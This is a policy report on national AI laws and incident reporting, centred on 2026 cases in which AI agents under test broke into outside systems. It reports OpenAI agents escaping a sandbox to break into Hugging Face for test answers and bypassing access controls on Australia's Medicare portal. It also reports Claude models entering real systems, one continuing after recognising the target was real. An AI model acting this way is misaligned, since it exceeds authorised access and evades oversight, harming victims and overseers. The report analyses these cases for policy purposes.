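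The grace period has not settled the main complaint, that companies can't tell what the law requires of them. Mok cites a survey of 101 South Korean AI start-ups in which 98% had no system for complying. A company can ask the ministry whether its product is high-impact, but the answer can take up to 60 days. In July, Edaily's *AI기본법 시행 반년…‘세계 두 번째’ 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026) found that businesses were still unsure what counts as high-impact. 김 (2026), in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*, reported the same confusion in November, along with criticism that the law has no adequate procedure for deciding who is responsible when an AI agent's own actions cause harm.

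South Korea's government plans to amend existing laws before writing new ones. The national AI strategy committee adopted this as a general principle on 6 November, with a separate law for defence and security, which the Act does not cover, according to *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정* (김, 2026).

### Japan's law without penalties

Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 relies on information requests, guidance and public disclosure instead of penalties, as Prabhakar and colleagues explain. Under the Act, the government can also study cases in which an AI system has harmed people or violated their rights, and companies are expected to cooperate.

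Publicity puts more pressure on some companies than on others. A Japanese bank that ignored the government's advice would have to explain itself to customers, shareholders and its own regulator. An obscure foreign website that makes fake nude images has little reputation to lose in Japan, and publicity might bring it more users.

A Japanese expert told Schwab and colleagues that companies understand a ministry's guidance to mean "obey". The expert cited guidance on screening telecommunications suppliers on national-security grounds, which did not name its target, though everyone knew who it was. This is one person's account, and it is more convincing as a description of companies that deal with a ministry every year than of an AI developer in San Francisco.

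The Japanese government has more direct control over what it buys. Under its June 2026 guideline on generative AI, ministries are to check suppliers' systems before use and again after a major model update. The guideline is not law, but a supplier that fails the checks can lose the contract. This gives an American developer that wants to sell to Japanese ministries a commercial reason to provide evidence that its system is safe, which the AI Promotion Act does not do.

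### China's checks before release

China requires something that neither South Korea nor Japan does: a developer has to satisfy officials before it offers a chatbot to the public. The main rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023. They require a security assessment and a filing with the authorities for any service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice this includes most public chatbots, and the process works much like a licence:

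1. The company tests its model and examines its training data, or hires someone else to do so.
2. It submits the results to the local office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator.
3. Officials review the documents and can test the model themselves.
4. Once the regulator accepts the filing, the company can open the service to the public.

A 2024 technical document from China's cybersecurity standards committee sets out the tests a company must run. The company needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions, and at least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a separate sample of questions it should not answer. The document lists 31 risks, beginning with content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the state. Others include discrimination and the infringement of people's rights.

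Frontier risks get much less attention. The same document tells companies to be careful with AI that might deceive people or copy itself, and to watch for AI being used to make malware or biological and chemical weapons, but it sets no test for any of these. China's AI Safety Governance Framework covers such dangers in more depth but is not binding. The 2023 measures also exempt models that a company has not offered to the public in China, so the filing rules would not apply if a Chinese developer's agents broke into another company during internal testing, as OpenAI's did in July 2026.

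China's other two sets of rules cover how people experience AI. Since September 2025, companies have had to put a visible or audible label on AI-made content that could mislead people, and embed hidden information in the file so that platforms can recognise it. Rules on services that imitate human personalities, such as AI companions, took effect on 15 July 2026. The draft of December 2025 would have required these services to remind users every two hours that they were talking to a machine, and to bring in a person if a user threatened suicide. Labels can make fraud harder and the companion rules may protect vulnerable people, but neither limits what a frontier model can do.

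China therefore has the strongest legal control over model release of the countries in this section, and uses it mostly to restrict the content that models produce. The regulator could add tests for hacking or weapons capabilities to the existing system. Such tests would also matter outside China, because independent assessments cited by Prabhakar and colleagues put the leading Chinese models only three to eight months behind the best closed American ones in mid-2026.

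### Canada, India, Singapore and Brazil

None of these four countries had a general AI law in force that binds frontier developers by the end of July 2026.

| Country | Main instrument | What it asks of developers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Artificial Intelligence and Data Act | Assess and reduce the risks of high-impact systems, with large fines | Lapsed in January 2025 |
| India | AI Governance Guidelines | Voluntary safeguards throughout a system's life | Published in November 2025, not binding |
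| Singapore | AI Verify and other testing tools | Voluntary tests with published methods | In use, not binding |
| Brazil | Bill 2338/2023 | Risk assessment, evaluation and incident reporting | In committee at the end of July 2026 |

Canada gave up on passing an AI statute after its bill fell when Parliament was suspended in January 2025, following two and a half years of debate. The government's 2026 strategy instead promises to expand the institute that studies and tests advanced AI. A Canadian expert consulted by Schwab and colleagues did not expect a general AI law, because the government's priority is to help companies sell AI. The expert also thought Canada's voluntary code had little influence, since the major frontier developers have not signed it.

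India's guidelines recommend that a person approve critical actions before an AI system takes them. This directly addresses the risk of losing control of AI agents, but developers are not required to follow the advice. The country's binding rules deal with online platforms. Since February 2026, a platform that fails to act on certain unlawful AI-made content can lose its legal protection from liability for what users post.

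Singapore gives better guidance on how to test AI models than most countries with binding laws do. Its tools describe specific attacks, such as hidden instructions that trick a model into misbehaving, and a small company can use the tools without hiring a team of specialists. They are less useful when a developer does not want to test its model.

Brazil's bill would go further than the other three countries' current policies, with evaluation duties much like the EU's. The Senate passed it in December 2024, but the lower house had not done so by the end of July 2026. Brazil already has many binding provisions on AI in criminal law and in rules for elections and the courts. These cover matters such as fake campaign videos and judges' use of AI, and do not apply to the developer of the underlying model.

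Kenya, Nigeria and Chile also had bills that would place demanding duties on developers, but none had passed by then. All three have small AI industries, and Brazil's is small compared with Japan's or Britain's. Schwab and colleagues wonder whether governments with smaller industries to protect are more willing to propose strict rules, but they say they cannot tell from their data.

### Should countries without frontier developers regulate models?

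Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, thinks middle powers gain little by trying to regulate frontier AI. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, he argues that because companies develop frontier models in the United States and China, other governments can only set conditions for selling those models in their markets. He adds that if a market is large enough, those conditions in effect regulate how an American company develops its models, and the US government will resist them.

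He accepts that this kind of influence worked for the EU's data-protection law, but thinks it depended on officials settling technical details while few politicians paid attention. AI is now a matter of national strategy, so a developer that finds a foreign rule too burdensome can ask the US government for help. He also doubts that the EU's rules for models add enough to California's SB 53 to justify the effort.

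Leicht's second objection is that the attempt does harm. A government that fights Washington over frontier safety uses up influence it may need for trade or defence, mostly for the benefit of people elsewhere. American opponents of AI regulation can then dismiss safety rules as a European import. He would rather these governments protect their own populations against AI-enabled crime and attacks, and prepare for income to move from local workers to American companies that are hard to tax. Leicht and Ball (2026), in *The Race Worth Winning*, similarly argue that these countries can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their own governments and economies.

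Leicht does leave some room for regulation. In *The Awareness Gap*, he says that rules across many of the countries left behind by AI could provide some leverage over its development, though he presents this as something they might try if they wanted to slow AI down. He has also proposed that allied democracies build their own frontier models, at a cost of about $500 billion over four years, according to Reed. If they succeeded, they would have their own frontier developer to regulate, and much of Leicht's argument would no longer apply to them.

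Schwab and colleagues reply that most of the twenty jurisdictions already do what Leicht recommends. The great majority of these jurisdictions' provisions concern how government departments, online platforms, banks and other businesses use AI. The researchers do not regard this as a failed attempt to copy the EU, because these governments may have chosen to regulate a different part of the industry.

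They disagree with him about how much can still be done at the level of models. Eleven of the jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's can act on what it finds. The others could give their bodies this power in their own law without waiting for an international agreement. They could also use government purchasing. If several large economies asked their suppliers for the same safety evidence, developers would have a reason to respond. Japan's government already asks its suppliers for such evidence under its purchasing guideline.

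This answers only part of Leicht's case. A count of provisions shows where governments have chosen to act, but his main claim is about power. The study has no evidence on whether any developer changed a model because of a middle power's law. The US government's intervention in X's court case against the EU supports his prediction of American resistance. Against his case, the European Commission has obtained information from OpenAI and Anthropic that they had not volunteered, though the EU is a far larger market than any other in the sample.

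In 2027, South Korea could provide a better test of how binding these laws are. If the ministry ends the grace period and asks an American developer for its risk-management plan, the developer will have to decide whether a market of about 52 million people is worth the paperwork. The fine is too small to affect that decision much.

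## Why did Australia decide to replace voluntary guidance with a regulator?

The Australian government proposed mandatory AI rules in 2024, dropped them in 2025 in favour of existing laws and voluntary guidance, and promised legislation again in 2026. On 10 November 2026 it announced a regulator to enforce safety duties on frontier developers. The government had decided to legislate before it learned that an OpenAI agent had broken into one of its websites in June 2026, so the break-in does not explain the decision to legislate.

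### The guardrails that never became law

In September 2024 the government published the Voluntary AI Safety Standard, which set out ten "guardrails" for organisations that develop or use AI, such as testing their systems, keeping records and letting people intervene. At the same time it proposed ten mandatory guardrails for high-risk uses and consulted on how to put them into law. That November a Senate committee backed the strongest option, a dedicated AI law for the whole economy. The committee also wanted general-purpose models to count as high-risk, according to ArtsHub's *Beacon of hope as Senate releases final report to stop AI theft*. The government did not table its response until 1 April 2026 (Australian Government, 2026).

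By then the government had abandoned the mandatory guardrails. Region (2026), an Australian news site, reports that it also scrapped a promised body of expert advisers a few months after announcing it, having spent almost A$200,000 searching for members. In the National AI Plan of December 2025, the government promised "regulation that recognises the rapid pace of technological change", but it relied on existing laws and voluntary standards.

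In November 2025, Australian ministers did announce a testing body, the Australian AI Safety Institute, to open in early 2026. Lundie (2025), in *Australia To Establish AI Safety Institute*, expected it to evaluate advanced systems and work alongside existing regulators. Australia's policy at the end of 2025 therefore looked much like Britain's.

### The July speech

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese reversed course in a speech at the University of Sydney on 15 July 2026. He promised national AI standards backed by legislation, which a new Office of AI in his department would draft. He said a "sector by sector" response had been natural until then, but the country now needed a coordinated one. Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI, data centre laws in policy pivot* quotes Kimberlee Weatherall, a professor at the university, who was not surprised because "merely aspiration and voluntary standards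 aren't doing a lot".

Most of Albanese's announcement concerned data centres and the protection of artists whose work companies use to train AI. Data centres would have to support new power supplies and use less water. Anadolu's *'We should not treat AI as a threat'* (2026) notes that he left the specific measures to later consultation. He also warned against leaving Australia's security to "foreign monopolies". Mondaq's *Five Decisions That Will Define Australia’s AI Future* cites the American export rules that govern access to models such as Mythos 5 as an example of this danger.

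Ed Husic, a Labor MP and former industry minister, argued more bluntly for regulation on the eve of the speech. He said that self-regulation had failed for decades and that no technology firm would limit its risks unless its rivals did too, according to FBC News' *‘Getting this right’* (2026). Anthropic gave a similar reason in February for withdrawing its pledge to pause.

### What the OpenAI agent reached

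On 18 June, four weeks before the speech, OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model that it did not intend to release. The model lacked some of the safeguards in OpenAI's public products. One of its tasks was to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. It looked for the answer on a statistics portal that the agency Services Australia runs for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. When the portal blocked access to some information, the model got round the restrictions.

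OpenAI reviewed its earlier training runs and found activity involving four government bodies. The table is based on the company's account in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026).

| Body | What OpenAI said its models did |
|---|---|
| Services Australia | Retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, and wrote files to the system |
| NSW Bureau of Crime Statistics and Research | Received configuration details, operational logs and website metadata through a public crime map |
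| Victorian Department of Health | Retrieved reporting settings and aggregate survey statistics, some of which may not have been meant for the public |
| Australian Institute of Health and Welfare | Retrieved statistics that appear to have been public, and failed in attempts to bypass access controls |

OpenAI found no evidence that its models had accessed anyone's medical or crime records. Officials explained that the Medicare portal holds only aggregate statistics and is separate from the systems that handle individual claims (News, *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites*, 2026). The government found no sign that the agent had gone further into Services Australia's network.

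Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles at first said that the agent had behaved on the other three websites as "a member of the public might", according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australia's Medicare Portal, Government Launches Probe* (2026). OpenAI's statement five days later does not fully support this, because members of the public do not normally try to bypass access controls, even unsuccessfully. In October OpenAI confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five Australian government websites, whereas its earlier statement had covered four bodies.

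### Twelve weeks before the government knew

OpenAI found the activity in mid-August, during a review it began after its agents broke into Hugging Face. It told Services Australia on 10 September by emailing a public address. Staff checked that inbox only once a day, AFP reports in The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026).

The news then spread slowly through the government. Services Australia told the national cyber security centre about the incident on 15 September and told its minister, Katy Gallagher, later that week. Albanese's office heard over the weekend, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*. Albanese disclosed the incident from New York on 24 September, Australian time, and said he had told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company had taken "way too long".

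OpenAI learned what its model had done about 56 days after the break-in, and the email came 84 days after it. If OpenAI had been required to report incidents on discovery, the government could have found out at most about 28 days earlier. For the government to find out any sooner, OpenAI would have needed to monitor its training runs better, or Services Australia would have needed to notice the intruder on its own.

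OpenAI apologised for both the access and its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), published on 28 September. Altman declined to attend a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October and sent Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer. Kwon told the Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence that OpenAI had delayed because "we wanted to understand more of the facts". He said the company had since learned that it was better to inform people early with partial information. He also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026).

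That admission matters for designing any reporting law, because the government may depend on the developer to find incidents as well as report them. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the committee they would welcome mandatory reporting. Anthropic had looked for similar cases involving Australian government systems and found none. Kwon said in The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* that OpenAI is now checking its agents' activity back to November 2025. The company was spending more than US$500,000 a day on the review and had informed over 100 organisations worldwide of incidents.

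### The rapid review

Albanese's department led a review of the incident with help from other agencies, including the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency. On 10 November the government published the review's 18 recommendations and accepted all of them. Albanese cited national security as the reason for keeping the full report secret, so most of the evidence behind the recommendations is not public.

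The review recommended that the government consider requiring companies to report, by fixed deadlines, cyber incidents caused by agents and "misaligned" behaviour, in which an AI system does something its developer or user did not intend. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), an analysis by an Australian law firm, infers that companies may have to report much more than conventional data breaches.

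Recommendation 4 is about protecting those who report incidents, near misses and weaknesses. Australia already has "limited use" protections, which restrict how the authorities can use information that a company volunteers about a cyber incident. Without such a rule, a company's lawyers may advise it to say as little as possible. But a careless company could use an early report to avoid penalties. To reduce this risk, the parliamentary committee later proposed that regulators could not use the reported information itself to impose penalties, but could still investigate independently and penalise what they found.

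The review also asked agencies to consider changes to the criminal law. Mayger (2026), in *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies*, describes two possible changes. One is criminal punishment for "egregious regulatory non-compliance". The other is a "failure to prevent" offence, which a company would commit if a model it developed caused harm and it had not taken reasonable steps to prevent this. The second would address a problem in the Medicare case, because computer-crime laws usually require intent to gain access, and nobody at OpenAI appears to have meant the model to break in.

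It is unclear whether OpenAI broke existing law. The Australian Federal Police said it had received no formal report of a crime and had not opened an investigation, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. Albanese did not answer directly when a journalist asked whether the company had escaped charges because it had technically broken no law. The government has not committed to creating either new offence; it accepted only a recommendation to consider them.

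Some of the response concerns the government's own weaknesses. The Medicare portal was an old system, and Gallagher asked for its data to move to a better-protected site. iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator* reports that the Home Affairs department also ordered agencies to finish surveying their systems by March 2027, to find settings that AI agents could exploit.

### Six duties and a regulator

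On the day it published the recommendations, the government said it would legislate for six duties on frontier AI companies:

1. Maintain security controls at every stage of development and deployment.
2. Identify and manage serious risks from their models.
3. Allow independent evaluation of the models.
4. Notify the government of incidents rapidly.
5. Maintain and publish safety and security frameworks.
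6. Respond to new standards and rules as the technology changes.

The first duty could cover an internal training run like the one in June. The third duty goes beyond California's SB 53, which does not require outside tests. Marlow, the imaginary developer, could face a penalty for turning independent evaluators away if the Australian law covered it.

A new regulator would enforce the duties with "significant penalties". The Australian AI Safety Institute would supply technical expertise and, officials said, carry out the independent assessments. Britain's Commons Business Committee has recommended a similar separation of testing from enforcement. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the plan provided for people capable of testing models and investigating incidents.

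None of the six duties expressly requires approval before release, and the announcement did not say whether the regulator could suspend a dangerous model. A developer might therefore allow an evaluation, disagree with the result and release the model anyway, unless the duty to manage risks is specific enough to prevent the release.

### What the government has not decided

The government had published no bill when it announced the plan. It expected to give more details by the end of 2026 and to introduce legislation in 2027. Until Parliament passes a law, the Voluntary AI Safety Standard remains in use and binds nobody. Several decisions will determine how much the law changes:

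- **Threshold.** Ministers described frontier AI as the most sophisticated models at the cutting edge, but have not chosen a test based on computing power, capability, revenue or anything else.
- **Incidents.** They have not defined a "serious risk" or a reportable incident, or said how many hours or days "rapidly" allows.
- **Penalties.** They have given no amounts and have not said whether directors could be personally liable.
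- **Start date.** They have not set one.
- **Foreign developers.** The duties would apply to every frontier company that wishes to operate in Australia, but it is unclear how far they would cover models that a company trains and tests abroad.

The last point is the hardest, because the model that entered the Medicare portal was never on sale in Australia, and a law that applied only to released models would not have covered it. OpenAI does business in the country, so Parliament could impose duties covering all its models as a condition of operating there, but inspectors in Canberra would still need access to work done overseas.

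According to Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026), the parliamentary committee's final report recommended placing evaluators with "employee-like access" inside frontier companies. It suggested that developers training abroad could meet this requirement through other countries' AI safety institutes. Australia would then not need to build a large inspectorate, but the arrangement would depend on foreign governments and institutes agreeing to share their work.

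### What explains the change?

Albanese's stated reasons for the July decision to legislate were public trust, national control over AI, and investment on terms that Australians would accept. The Medicare incident cannot have prompted the decision, because the government first heard of the incident in September. The Hugging Face attack is also an unlikely cause, because OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack only in late July.

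The incident probably explains why the government added a safety regulator and put so much weight on reporting. Ministers announced the regulator together with the results of the Medicare review. They also complained more about the delay than about the damage, which Albanese called "minor in terms of direct implications". This is an inference, because the July plan left its details open and might have led to a regulator anyway.

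The committee influenced the content of the plan. Its Labor chair, Jo Briskey, and Liberal deputy chair, Jonno Duniam, wrote to Albanese on 12 October calling for independent checks and clear reporting deadlines, according to UA.News' *Australian committee recommends oversight of AI companies*. Piper Alderman found that each of the six duties reflects a recommendation in the letter. Support from both main parties also made the plan politically safer. But the committee wrote the letter after questioning OpenAI about the breach, so it is hard to separate the committee's influence from that of the breach. The committee's final report, with 46 recommendations, came after the announcement, so it cannot have prompted the plan.

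Public opinion was already unfavourable to AI before the Medicare incident became public. In a JWS Research survey in August, 44% of Australians saw AI as a risk and 17% as an opportunity. Albanese said in November that AI companies needed a "social licence", and linked this to the American midterm elections a week earlier. His government wants more data centres and wants companies to train frontier models in Australia, which is difficult if voters oppose both.

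Yet distrust alone does not explain the timing. In November 2025 a University of Queensland survey found that only 23% of Australians trusted technology companies to make AI safe, according to a campaigners' release, *AI experts cautiously optimistic about Government's AI Safety Institute announcement* (EIN Presswire, 2025). A few weeks later the government still published a plan without the mandatory guardrails.

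Britain also learned of the summer's break-ins but did not propose a regulator. Australia probably responded differently partly because an AI agent had entered one of its government systems, which made the risk a domestic matter, and partly because its officials were already drafting AI legislation when they learned of the breach. British ministers had no AI bill under way.

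## Who must tell governments about a serious AI incident?

The Medicare portal was one of many outside systems that AI agents entered during training and tests in 2026. The developers told some governments about these incidents and perhaps not others, and AI laws may have required only a few of those notices. In early December the EU had the broadest reporting duty in force, and California had a narrower one. Britain, Australia and the US Congress were still working on their own reporting duties.

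### The summer's break-ins

In July OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of agents running on two models, one of which was a research prototype it never intended to release. The test environment was designed to keep the agents off the open internet, but they found a way out. OpenAI (2026) said at the time that the agents guessed Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test and broke into its systems to get them. Between 11 and 13 July they accessed credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories.

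Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found six in which Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with its testing partner, Irregular, had left a connection open. In the most serious case, Claude got into a database with several hundred rows of a company's data. One model kept attacking after it recognised that its target was real, while a newer one stopped.

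By October, ITPro had counted four versions of Claude that had breached outside systems. In November, the European commissioner Virkkunen said other companies had also had incidents but did not name them, according to ECO. Incidents also happen in government testing. Schwab and colleagues report that AISI recorded 19 events in which agents under test took unsanctioned action against real systems and people. A reporting duty that applied only to developers would not cover these events.

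### When each company knew and whom it told

| Incident | Company knew | Affected organisation told | European Commission told | UK and US governments told | Public told |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents enter Hugging Face, 11–13 July | 20 July, after internal alerts from 27 June | 20 July | Before publication, exact date not established | Not established | 21 July, though Hugging Face had announced the break-in on 16 July |
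| Claude models enter three organisations, from April | 24 July | 27 July, but Anthropic could reach only two of the three | Before publication, exact date not established | Not established | 30 July |
| OpenAI agent enters Australia's Medicare portal, 18 June | Mid-August | 10 September | Not established | Not established | 24 September, by the prime minister |

It is debatable when OpenAI knew about the incident. According to OpenAI's technical report, a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June about unusual activity inside the company's research network. Staff traced the activity to a hacking test and decided they did not need to stop the test. A second alert, on 5 July, led them to discover that someone or something had taken over part of the research system. They fixed the weaknesses they had found and resumed the tests on 7 July. The agents were on the internet again the next day.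 OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

On 16 July Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced that an autonomous AI system had broken into Hugging Face, but did not identify whose it was. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, notes that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face that day to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI. Four days later OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel credentials its investigators had found, and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI realised only then that its own agents had carried out the breach.

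OpenAI told Hugging Face about the break-in on the day it made the connection, so a legal deadline starting then would have changed nothing. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* measures the delay from the break-in itself. Anthropic took three days to contact the organisations its models had entered, but the earliest cases, from April, had gone unnoticed for between 85 and 114 days. The two organisations it reached hadn't noticed either. In the Medicare case, too, more time passed before OpenAI discovered the incident than after. A duty to monitor tests properly might therefore reveal more incidents, and sooner, than a shorter reporting deadline would.

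Outsiders have to rely on OpenAI for much of this chronology. OpenAI commissioned two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the agents' behaviour, but asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period excludes the internal alerts and the days when OpenAI identified its agents as the intruders.

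It is also unclear when the British and American governments heard about the incidents. OpenAI's July statement and Anthropic's account of its incidents do not mention telling any government. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face had reported the break-in to law enforcement but could not yet tell them who was responsible.

### Which notices did a law require?

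The European Commission said that OpenAI and Anthropic told it about the July incidents before they told the public. Virkkunen later said the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, but both statements can be true because she was speaking about several months of incidents at more than two companies. She also said that companies must always report such incidents. However, the AI Act required the July reports only if the incidents were serious enough and the Act covers models in testing, which is disputed.

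California's SB 53 had been in force since January, but it mostly covers incidents that cause death or injury, and nobody was hurt. The state keeps the reports it receives confidential, so the public would not know if either company had filed one. New York's law had not yet taken effect. None of these AI laws required the developers to tell the public or the organisations whose systems their models had entered.

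Older data breach laws usually require the organisation that was attacked to report it. Hugging Face, for example, promised to contact any affected customers and partners "as required". These reports are limited because the victim may not know whose AI was involved. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions took services offline after an attack in November, and the prime minister could say only that its speed and nature suggested AI tools, according to Nation.Cymru's *Plaid Cymru MP urges Burnham to push for global AI safeguards*.

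The Hugging Face case is a good reason to require reports from developers as well as victims. The victim knew about the attack, and the developer had the evidence of who was behind it. If both had reported to the same agency, officials might have connected the attack to that evidence before 20 July.

### The reporting duties compared

Two of the regimes in the table are laws already in force, and a third, New York's, takes effect in January 2027. The EU's Code of Practice is voluntary, and the other three are still proposals.

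| Regime | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Who must report | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | "Without undue delay" | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Providers of models with systemic risk | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
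| EU Code of Practice | As in the Act, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days depending on the harm, and 5 days for a cybersecurity breach | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Companies that sign the safety chapter | None of its own, but the Act's fines stand behind it |
| California, SB 53 | Death or injury from loss of control or from tampering with or theft of model weights, catastrophic harm, or some cases of a model deceiving its developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services | Frontier developers | $1 million per violation, for large developers only |
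| New York, RAISE Act | Similar to California's | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Frontier developers | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | A "critical safety incident" | In the June draft, 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | In the June draft, federal and state regulators | Frontier developers | $1 million per violation per day |
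| UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | A significant incident affecting the systems of a regulated organisation | 24 hours, with a fuller report within 72 hours | The organisation's regulator and the National Cyber Security Centre | Essential services, data centres, IT providers and designated critical suppliers | Based on turnover |
| Australian proposal | Not yet defined | "Rapidly" | The government | Frontier companies operating in Australia | "Significant", with no amount given |

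The deadlines for the FRONTIER Act come from Tech Times's description of an earlier discussion draft, so the sponsors may have changed them. Saxena reports that in September Jay Obernolte hoped the bill would get a committee hearing in November.

Nathaniel Moran, a Republican congressman from Texas, has proposed a bill requiring developers of designated AI models to report dangerous activity to the US Commerce Department within seven days of discovering it, even if it has harmed nobody. Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence* lists examples such as a model that resists shutdown or tries to evade human oversight. The department would have to tell congressional leaders about the most serious incidents within 48 hours.

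The British bill would also let regulators designate suppliers to essential services as critical and hold them to security standards (Hunton, *Draft UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill Enters UK Parliament*, 2025). The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the bill was due back in the Lords on 7 December (Business Quarter, *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges*, 2026).

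One of those amendments, which the government proposed on 19 October, concerns AI. How much it would do is disputed:

- Miller, in *Cyber security*, says that it would let the government gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. When an MP asked the minister for an example of such an incident, he said he might have to write to her.
- Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, argues that it would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and penalise those that refuse. A developer could come within its scope as a critical supplier if, for example, an energy company used its model.

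Both are opinion articles. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says the purpose is to learn how AI incidents happen and prevent them from happening again, which is closer to Miller's description. The government still has to consult industry and write secondary legislation, so developers cannot yet tell whether they would have to report anything.

### A break-in at a furniture maker

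Suppose Marlow, the imaginary developer, is based in California and has signed the EU's Code of Practice. During an internal test of an unreleased model, one of its agents enters a server that belongs to a furniture maker in Leeds. The agent reads some files and leaves without doing lasting damage. Marlow finds out two days later.

California would probably never learn of this incident. Nobody was hurt, and the damage is far below the $1 billion that SB 53 treats as catastrophic. The law requires a report without any damage in only one case, when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and show a materially increased catastrophic risk. If Marlow's agent only used a connection that someone had left open, as Claude did, it deceived nobody. If it hid its activity from Marlow's monitors, lawyers could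 reasonably disagree about whether the catastrophic risk had materially increased. From January, lawyers would probably have to answer much the same question for New York, but within 72 hours.

Under the EU AI Act's definition, accessing some furniture designs is not a serious incident. The Code also covers serious cybersecurity breaches, so Marlow might have to send the AI Office a first report within five days of learning that its model was involved. Marlow could argue that the breach was not serious, that the Act does not cover a model in testing, or that a break-in in Leeds did not affect the EU. The last argument would be much harder to make if the server were in Lyon.

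The break-in happened in Britain, but neither company would have to report it under the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, because neither runs an essential service, a data centre or an IT service. If the server belonged to a company that manages IT for hospitals, that company would have to report a significant incident within 24 hours. It would also have to tell any customers the incident had probably harmed. Marlow would have to report the incident only if a regulator had designated it a critical supplier.

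The FRONTIER Act would require a report only if the break-in counted as a critical safety incident. Moran's bill would require one if the agent had tried to evade human oversight and Marlow's model was on the Commerce Department's list. Australia's proposed duty would probably not apply, since the break-in has nothing to do with Australia, although ministers have not yet defined a reportable incident.

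Marlow could therefore know about the break-in without any government knowing. None of these AI rules would clearly require Marlow to tell the furniture maker either.

### What the duties miss

OpenAI's second alert is a good argument for making companies report near misses, which are events that could have caused serious harm but did not. If a regulator had heard on 6 July about agents taking over part of OpenAI's research system, it could have asked the company to keep the tests switched off. The intrusion into Hugging Face's production systems came five days later. But the leaders responsible for incidents at OpenAI did not yet know how much the agents were communicating with one another, so a report might have described little more than a compromised server. A regulator that received thousands of such reports could easily have missed the importance of this one.

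Miller gives a smaller example from his own company, HelmGuard, where an agent tried to fetch secrets from a live system and the company's defences stopped it. He says that under the UK bill, companies would report such an event voluntarily, if at all. Data centres may be an exception, because the bill defines a data-centre incident to include one that "could have had" a significant impact. Baroness Neville-Jones proposed deleting those words, according to an amendment paper for UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. By contrast, Ben Spencer, a Conservative shadow minister, proposed that reports also identify new kinds of failure in autonomous systems, even when someone had prevented the damage, according to TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 15* (2026).

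Reporting rules in the EU and California are also weak on unreleased models. The EU's Code of Practice calls for reports on a fairly broad range of incidents, but the Act behind it may not apply before a model reaches the market. California's SB 53 applies to large enough models whether or not the developer has released them, but almost nothing that happens in a test would be harmful enough to report. A law that covered the same models as SB 53 and the same incidents as the Code would fairly clearly have applied to the Hugging Face incident.

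Several small events can also add up to a serious one. Besides breaking into Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents used exposed passwords or similar credentials to enter one account on each of four other online services, and a few more accounts in other tests. Two of the four accounts gave the agents somewhere to store data or a route for their traffic. A lawyer who assessed each intrusion separately might find nothing to report, but together the intrusions show that agents repeatedly used other people's credentials.

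A 2026 comparison by Gomez and colleagues, as summarised by Schwab and colleagues, found that neither SB 53 nor the AI Act counts related incidents together when each is below the threshold, requires reports of near misses, or lets anyone escalate an incident because its harm would be irreversible. The EU's Code partly accounts for irreversibility, because its shortest deadline, two days, applies to serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Schwab and colleagues found the same gaps across the 20 jurisdictions they studied.

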